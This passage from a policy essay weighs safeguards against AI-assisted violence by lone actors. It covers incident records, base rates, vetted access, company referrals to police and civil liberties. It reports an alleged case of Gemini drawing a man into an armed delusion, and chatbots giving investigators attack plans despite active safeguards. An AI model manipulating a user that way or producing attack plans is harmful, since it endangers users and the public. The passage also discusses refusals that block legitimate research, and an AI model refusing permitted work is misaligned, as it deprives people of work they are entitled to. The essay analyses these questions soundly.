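In *the handler was the app*, dexteringram discusses Boko Haram alongside the stranger case of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man. His family's lawsuit against Google alleges that the company's Gemini chatbot drew him into a delusion and sent him, armed, to intercept a truck near Miami's airport in September 2025. No truck came, and he later killed himself. If the allegations are true, he may have believed he was doing right. But he was not a well-meaning unilateralist in the model's sense, because a second opinion or a vote would be unlikely to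 correct his kind of error.

The shortage may be because such harm is rare, or because nobody is able to record it. A terrorist plot is a crime, so police investigate it, seize the suspect's devices and read the conversations. Prosecutors then describe those conversations in court, where journalists and researchers can find them. A well-meaning person who makes a bad decision on an AI system's advice has often broken no law, so nobody seizes their devices. If there is an investigation, investigators may attribute the harm to an accident or a faulty product and never ask where the idea came from, and the person has good reason not to mention it.

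Incident databases that rely on the news have the same bias. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry titled *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), based on a press article. The entry qualifies as an incident because the article reports deaths and damage linked to AI. A mistake that no journalist connects with AI is unlikely to be included.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of AI-assisted terrorist plots become public, but only 2% of the harmful mistakes that well-meaning people make with AI. Twenty plots would then produce about twelve known cases, roughly as many as ICCT found, while twenty harmful mistakes would have a 67% chance of producing none. Even with 148 mistakes, that chance would be 5%. A list of twelve plots and no mistakes is therefore compatible with mistakes being several times as common as plots, but also with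 there being no mistakes at all, and the existing lists cannot show which is true.

Malicious use also goes unrecorded, though less often. Every list omits plotters who were never detected, including those who ran an open model on their own computer and wiped it, so the known plotters are probably more careless than the rest. ICCT also covers only some regions. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports a case outside them, in which an Al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT for research before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

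### How far a dozen cases can take us

The recorded cases establish that people with harmful aims use AI to prepare attacks. The known attacks relied mostly on familiar means such as guns and explosives. Both findings hold even though the sample is biased, because a few well-documented cases are enough to show that something happens.

The recorded plots can't establish rates or how much difference AI made, because nobody has a comparison group of similar plotters without AI. The OECD entry calls the role of AI "pivotal" because AI provided information that facilitated the harm. But a chatbot can give an attacker information that a library or an accomplice would have supplied just as well.

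We can't yet learn much from the overall level of terrorism either. Lecerf and colleagues conclude that the threat in Europe is persistent and has not fundamentally changed, which is mild evidence against the idea that AI has already transformed it. But most of the reports they analysed came out in 2025, when Broekaert and Webber were only beginning to see a rise.

The cases are least informative about catastrophes. None of ICCT's twelve plots led to one, but if every such plot had a 22% chance of ending in catastrophe, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in twelve. Nobody believes the chance is near that high, but twelve cases are too few to rule it out. Forecasters worry about far smaller risks. Even at Righetti's figure for much more capable AI without added safeguards, about 1% a year, there would be a 37% chance of a century passing without an epidemic from a lone attack.

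## Which safeguards reach which actors

The people in the recorded plots would probably have ignored a request to wait for a second opinion. The virologist might have agreed to wait, but software that searches for violent messages would not have found her. Advice works only on people who mean well, and punishment deters only people who fear it, but a locked door can stop people whatever their intentions or fears.

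### What each safeguard needs from a person

The entries in this table are rough judgments about how often each safeguard would prevent or limit the harm.

| Safeguard | What it needs | Well-meaning unilateralist | Malicious actor | Reckless actor | Ideologically motivated actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation norms, advice to wait | Goodwill | Often | Never, and it may inform him | Rarely | Sometimes |
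| Punishment or liability for causing deaths | Fear | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Rarely |
| Punishment for acting without a licence | Fear | Often | Sometimes | Often | Rarely |
| Vetted access to AI systems | Nothing | Rarely | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Screening of orders for dangerous materials | Nothing | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | Often |
| Monitoring of AI use for signs of violence | Nothing | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
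| A second person's approval, enforced by a lock | Nothing | Often | Often | Often | Often |
| Stronger defences, such as vaccines and software fixes | Nothing | Often | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |

Consultation can work on an ideologically motivated actor who has a fact wrong, if someone he trusts corrects it. It fails on a malicious actor because he does not share his advisers' aim of avoiding harm.

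The two rows on punishment differ mainly for the virologist. She expects nobody to die, so a penalty for causing deaths hardly worries her. A penalty for releasing a virus without a licence would apply even if her virus worked as she intended, so she would have to weigh the risk of prison. Either penalty can deter a reckless actor, although someone who is fined can't pay more than they own, which may be far less than the damage.

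Vetting rarely stops someone as well qualified as the virologist. It stops malicious people more often, but only because most of them don't have a scientific career, so a malicious scientist with a clean record would also pass.

A company that sells dangerous materials can screen the order and the customer without knowing what the customer believes or whether an AI system helped them. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) notes that export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict access to chemicals, not to information about their toxicity. Screening stops amateurs of every type, but a licensed laboratory can still get its materials.

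Requiring a second person's approval may be the least familiar safeguard in the table. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that companies let only a few employees see very sensitive information, and only with other employees' approval. A laboratory could do the same with a freezer that takes two keys. The virologist could then not release the virus without somebody else's consent, so she would no longer be a lone actor. This gives much the same protection as a deference norm but doesn't rely on her to comply. It fails if the second person is an accomplice or approves without checking, and it requires somebody to control the freezer.

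Stronger defences, such as vaccines, get a lower rating against malicious actors than against the well-meaning virologist, because malicious actors can look for a virus that the vaccines don't cover, while the virologist isn't trying to get around any defence.

### When a block also stops useful work

Safeguards that work without an actor's goodwill usually apply regardless of motive, so they also stop people with good reasons. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and accept that a restriction may reduce useful work more than it reduces misuse. They think restrictions are justified when other measures are not enough, the potential harm is high, and there is a narrow way to restrict the dangerous ability.

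It is hard to design a safeguard that blocks only harmful uses. In 2023, OpenAI's image generator refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. That refusal did little harm, but Bernardi and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a developer removes an AI system's knowledge of virology to hinder bioterrorists. This might also hinder students and the scientists who fight diseases.

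Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as intentional, so it excludes accidents. The virologist's work therefore counts as use under their definitions, and a refusal that stopped her would count against the restriction, although it would save two million people. This makes restrictions look slightly worse than they are in fields where an honest mistake can kill millions. Suppose a block stops many well-meaning projects that would each save one life on average. The block would still save lives overall if more than one in two million of those projects would kill as many people as hers.

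Nobody knows what proportion of blocked researchers would cause harm, but most would lose something for no benefit. Blocking later in the process affects fewer people. Refusing to discuss viruses affects every biology student who asks how viruses mutate, while screening orders affects only people who try to buy certain materials.

### Ten attackers among a million users

A company could avoid much of this burden if it could tell attackers from everyone else, but attackers are so rare that most of the people flagged by even a very good test would be innocent.

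Suppose a company has one million users, ten of them malicious. Its test catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags about ten malicious users and 10,000 innocent ones, so a flagged user has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious. For half of the flagged users to be malicious, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 100,000.

The test is also nearly useless against honest mistakes. Suppose 100 of the innocent users are about to make an error as bad as the virologist's. The test is designed to detect malice and they have none, so it flags about one of them, and a careful reviewer would then clear that user.

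Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on what happens to the people flagged. About 1,000 innocent people are flagged for every attacker, so a response is worthwhile only if stopping one attacker prevents more than 1,000 times the harm the response does to one innocent person. A follow-up question that takes a minute passes this test easily if the attacker might kill somebody. An armed police raid on every flagged home probably doesn't, unless the attackers could kill a great many people.

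A second check can make it more likely that a flagged person is malicious. If human reviewers clear 99% of the innocent people and keep 90% of the attackers, about 100 innocent people and nine attackers remain, so a person still on the list has about an 8% chance of being malicious. This assumes that the reviewers and the software make unrelated mistakes. They probably share some, since both could wrongly flag a novelist who writes a convincing murderer.

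### What a stated purpose is worth

An attacker can claim to be working on a vaccine as easily as a virologist can, but AI companies still have to give some weight to users' stated purposes. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) recognises that people ask about violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons. The company aims to allow these conversations but leave out detailed instructions that could help someone cause harm. It also looks for patterns across long conversations, because a message that seems harmless alone may not seem so alongside the others.

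A user who states a purpose can discuss the subject but does not get the most dangerous details. This is a sensible compromise, since a historian can usually manage without the instructions. It reduces what an attacker can gain by lying, but it also withholds details from an honest chemist who needs them.

In October OpenAI went further in restricting what ChatGPT says about past mass attacks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give less detail about them whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even when the information is available elsewhere online. It will also answer more cautiously when recent chats show warning signs. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that users under 18 will also lose access to practical information about weapons. Because the limit on mass-attack detail applies whatever reason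 users give, they have no incentive to lie about it. The drawback is that people such as teachers and crime researchers now get the same answer as everyone else.

Refusals of this kind are unreliable. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the four chatbots that gave its investigators attack plans all did so after their safeguards had activated.

### Vetted access for biology and cybersecurity

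Companies can also ask users for evidence of their purpose instead of relying on what they say it is. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a programme to give vetted life scientists a less restricted version. In February 2026 it started one for cybersecurity, in which people who verify their identity can do defensive work that the usual safeguards might block. OpenAI's early access for open-source projects such as PHP followed the same general approach.

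Anderljung and Hazell describe similar measures as user restrictions. A company can verify its customers' identities, as banks do, check them against lists of known scammers or suspected terrorists, and cut off people who break the rules. They add that these restrictions work only while the company runs the model itself, and open models tend to catch up within months.

Checking a user's identity is a much weaker safeguard than checking their intent. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* states that from July 2026 the company may ask consumers to confirm their age or identity. An identity check could make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and it would let the police know whom to look for, but it wouldn't show whether a first-time user planned to make a vaccine or a weapon.

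Vetting can at least reduce how much restrictions slow useful work. A hospital laboratory that passes no longer loses hours to refusals, so the company can afford to be stricter with anonymous users. Scientists without a well-known employer may find it harder to pass, even if they are careful and honest. The virologist would pass, so the company would also have to attach conditions to the access, such as a second reviewer for anything that could spread from person to person.

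### When companies call the police

AI companies also report some users to the police. In a 2025 post that Al-Sibai quotes, OpenAI said its staff reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others, and that it might contact the police about "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others."

That threshold proved too high in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister in February 2026 that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because users don't always discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would have referred the shooter's account to the police.

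By April 2026, OpenAI was using software to flag conversations, which trained staff then read in context. Staff could dismiss the flag, ban the user, or pass a more serious case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notified the police when it found an imminent and credible risk to others, and asked mental health and behavioural experts about difficult cases.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports that governments sent the company 146 requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of the year. OpenAI therefore referred more cases on its own initiative in three months than the 174 requests of these two kinds that it received in the previous six.

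OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so a test that wrongly flagged 1% of them would flag millions. Its process is evidently far stricter than that, but 200 referrals could include 150 averted attacks or 150 false alarms. As Rijo notes, the company gave no figures for arrests, charges, countries or earlier quarters.

Anthropic has published less about when it will report users to the police. It discloses users' information to governments only in response to valid legal process or in emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. An older version of its *Privacy Policy* already let the company disclose personal data when it judged this necessary to protect anyone's health and safety. In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Wilkins (2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling the company's chatbot, Claude, about violent ideas. In *Claude Can't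 Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two referrals within six weeks and complains that the company has published no threshold for either.

Officials mostly want AI companies to do more. In December 2026, district attorneys from across New York asked the companies to have people review high-risk conversations and to make emergency referrals when warranted, according to *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026). Florida's attorney general wants a law that would make companies pay heavy fines and compensate victims if their chatbots play a role in crimes, as Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports.

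This kind of liability deters the company, so it can reduce the danger even from an attacker who can't be deterred. It also gives the company a reason to report too many people, because missing an attacker could cost it a fortune and a false report costs it little unless the law also protects the people it reports.

### Two ways to misjudge a person

A company or police force can treat a well-meaning person as a suspect, or an attacker as someone who merely made a mistake.

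The damage from undue suspicion is easy to underestimate because it comes mainly from preventing conversations. If the five virologists fear that describing a dangerous result will bring the police, they may stop talking to one another. The risk of a harmful release would then rise from about 1% back to 58%, even though they would be just as honest and competent as before. Some may also move from a monitored AI system to an open model.

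Suspicion can also keep the police's best sources from coming forward. The Unabomber's brother recognised his writing, and people close to a plotter often notice something before any software does. They are less likely to call the police if they expect a heavy-handed response to somebody who may only need help.

An attacker gains access and time when others treat him as merely mistaken. If he is warned that he has broken the rules, he learns which words to avoid next time. The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around a ban by using a second account. A referral might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given the police about eight months to try.

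For an act that could kill millions, giving an attacker time is a worse mistake in any single case than treating a well-meaning person as an attacker, but there are far more opportunities to make the second mistake. In the base-rate example, a company that treats every flagged user as an attacker is wrong about 1,000 times for each time it is right. The public also hears much less about the second mistake. A missed attack is on the news for weeks, while nobody reports on a vaccine that a scientist gave up on or a flaw that two researchers never discussed.

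Some safeguards avoid both mistakes because they don't require anyone to judge a person's motives. For example, a laboratory can require two signatures from everyone who handles a certain virus, and a supplier can screen every order for a dangerous material. By treating everyone the same way, the laboratory and the supplier accuse no one and give an attacker no special trust. These rules suit the most dangerous steps, where few people are involved and each can tolerate a delay, but it would be unreasonable to apply them to every question someone asks a chatbot.

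When a company has to judge a user, it can match its response to the strength of the evidence. It might leave out a detail on a faint suspicion, end the conversation on a stronger one, and call the police only after people have reviewed the case closely. OpenAI's rules roughly follow this order. An innocent user under faint suspicion loses only the omitted detail, and the virologist can still ask a colleague about it.

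### The civil-liberties objection

Many people were angry when they learned in 2025 that OpenAI scanned conversations and might report them. They had treated ChatGPT as private, and some had probably told it things they would tell no one else. People who know a company might read their conversations may avoid discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot, including thoughts they would never act on and might have got help with.

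A mistaken report can also be dangerous. Storyboard18 describes critics' fear of "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to an innocent person's home. A malicious person could in principle cause such a report deliberately by typing threats into someone else's account.

A government could tell companies to monitor for dissent as well as violence. Anderljung and Hazell list domestic surveillance by authoritarian governments among the misuses of AI, and cite its part in the persecution of the Uyghurs in China. Monitoring that protects people from lone actors can therefore expose them to abuse by a government, which is much more powerful. If Ćirković is right that oppressive surveillance radicalises people, such monitoring may also produce more lone actors.

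OpenAI's rules address some of the objections to monitoring. Only trained reviewers see flagged conversations, under confidentiality requirements and with limited access to user information. Most cases end with a ban and never reach the police, and users can appeal. Defenders of monitoring can add that confidentiality has limits in other settings too, since therapists in many places may warn the police if a patient seems about to kill someone.

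These protections are weaker after a referral than before it. A successful appeal restores the user's account, but it doesn't undo an arrest. OpenAI cited one Brazilian case as evidence that its referrals do good. Rijo reports that a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son spent 54 days in custody before the court released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but if the lawyer is right about the missing replies, the investigators lacked context that OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to consider.

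The comparison with therapists is only partly convincing, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions. A reviewer at an AI company has to judge from a stranger's words, perhaps in translation, whether the person is describing a real plan, writing fiction or going through temporary distress.

Better evidence could settle part of the dispute. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful figure would be the proportion of referrals that turned out to be baseless. If it were 5%, the objection would be much weaker, and if it were 95%, few people would defend the practice as it stands. People who object to the scanning itself would still object even if the figure were low.

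### Preparing society for what gets through

Most of the safeguards so far try to control what an AI system can do or who can use it. Bernardi and colleagues argue that such controls will weaken over time. Training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, governments would have to supervise more and more small developers, and eventually perhaps individual citizens. Some developers will leave out safeguards, some countries won't require them, and people will steal or leak models that have them.

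They want society to put more effort into adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a given AI ability once it has spread. They compare this to climate policy, where countries cut their emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. Adaptation can happen at three points:

- Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. Screening of orders does this, and so does a credible threat of punishment.
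- Defence accepts that somebody will try, and makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Staff training against fraudulent emails is their example, and for a virus it could mean masks and cleaner indoor air.
- Remedy limits the damage after the attempt has succeeded, for instance with treatments, compensation or spare equipment.

The framework covers accidents as well as deliberate misuse, an advantage over policies that begin by looking for bad intent. Defence and remedy can protect people from the virologist even if no one noticed her beforehand.

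In the earlier example with 1,000 well-meaning people and five attackers, the safeguard that worked only on the attackers lowered the probability of the harm from 85% to 77%. A defence that stops four in five harmful attempts, whoever makes them, lowers it to 31%. The last figure assumes that the defence works equally well on both groups, but an attacker who studies it will probably beat it more often.

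Adaptation also weakens the case for restricting AI. If hospitals can withstand cyberattacks, governments have less reason to forbid the publication of a model that might help with one, and researchers can keep the benefits of openness. Similarly, there is less reason to avoid teaching AI systems about virology if society can withstand an outbreak.

The main difficulty is speed, especially in biology, where a new vaccine may take as long to arrive as an AI ability takes to reach open models. Someone also has to pay for defences long before anyone knows which ones will be needed. This favours measures that don't depend on a particular virus, such as masks and cleaner indoor air. These would also help against natural outbreaks, so the money would not be wasted even if no lone actor ever released anything.
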